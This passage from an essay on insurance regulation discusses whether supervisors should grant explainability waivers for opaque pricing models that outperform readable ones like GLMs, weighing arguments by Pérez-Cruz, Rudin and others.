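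The experiments on reviewers suggest that **human review** works best when the reviewer can check the model's answer against a photograph or medical record. It therefore adds little for prices, which reviewers can't check this way.

**Readiness to withdraw the model** limits the damage from errors once someone has found them. The insurer needs a working replacement, such as a GLM that it keeps up to date and runs alongside the opaque model. It also needs records of who received which price. Switching off a model takes minutes, but existing customers may go on paying the wrong premium for a year unless the insurer can identify and refund them.

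### A waiver for better models

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors openly recognize a possible trade-off between explainability and performance. As a first step, supervisors could make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing the two under widely varying conditions. Rudin similarly proposes that organizations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin also considers a stricter rule that would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well.

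The disagreement starts when the opaque model performs better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let companies use a model that doesn't fully meet explainability standards if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler, more traditional models. They argue that a ban could stop banks and insurers from managing risks well and improving service. The waiver would come with conditions:

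- The model must fall only slightly short of the explainability standard, and the supervisor must consider how risky its use is.
- The company must add safeguards, which might include frequent stability tests, some of them by outsiders, as well as monitoring, better data governance and human oversight.
- Circuit breakers could stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations.
- If the model could seriously harm customers or the company's soundness, the company could have to be ready to stop using it quickly when a relevant flaw appears.

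They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a company must hold. Supervisors might allow opaque models only for certain risks, or set a stricter floor on the results so the model can't lower the requirement too far.

### The case against waivers

A customer might reasonably object that better average performance doesn't help someone with a wrong price. The insurer benefits first from more accurate pricing, and customers benefit only if competition makes insurers pass the gain on. Customers whose premiums rise would get a weaker explanation than before. A supervisor also can't waive rights that other laws give the customer. If the GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply, the customer can still ask for the procedure "actually applied", and an insurer with a waiver might be unable to give an adequate answer.

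Supervisors also have reason to be cautious about waivers, because they would have to rely largely on a comparison for which the insurer chose the data, the measure and the simple model. On the French data, Tab-TRM beats the GLM by 2.1% but the pairwise network by only 0.3%, so the choice of comparison model could decide whether the insurer gets a waiver. Past claims can also contain the same mistake as the model, as with the old roofs. There is no accepted measure of how good an explanation is, so it is hard to tell when a model falls only slightly short. And once one insurer had a waiver, its competitors would presumably ask for the same.

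Refusing every waiver can also harm customers. The young driver who pays €660 instead of €500 can get a complete and accurate explanation of the formula but still pays €160 too much.

When pricing car insurance, an insurer should have to show that its opaque model clearly beats the best readable model it can build, including one with curves and interactions. The French results suggest that few opaque models would. It is easier to justify exempting a tool that sorts photographs of damaged cars from this requirement, because no short formula can sort them and the person who opens the claim can see when the tool is wrong.

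Any waiver should also expire, because readable models are improving. The pairwise network that Richman and colleagues introduced in 2025 had a loss of 23.667, better than the 23.711 for the best of the less readable networks they compared it with. An insurer with a waiver for one of those less readable networks would then have needed a new reason to keep the waiver.
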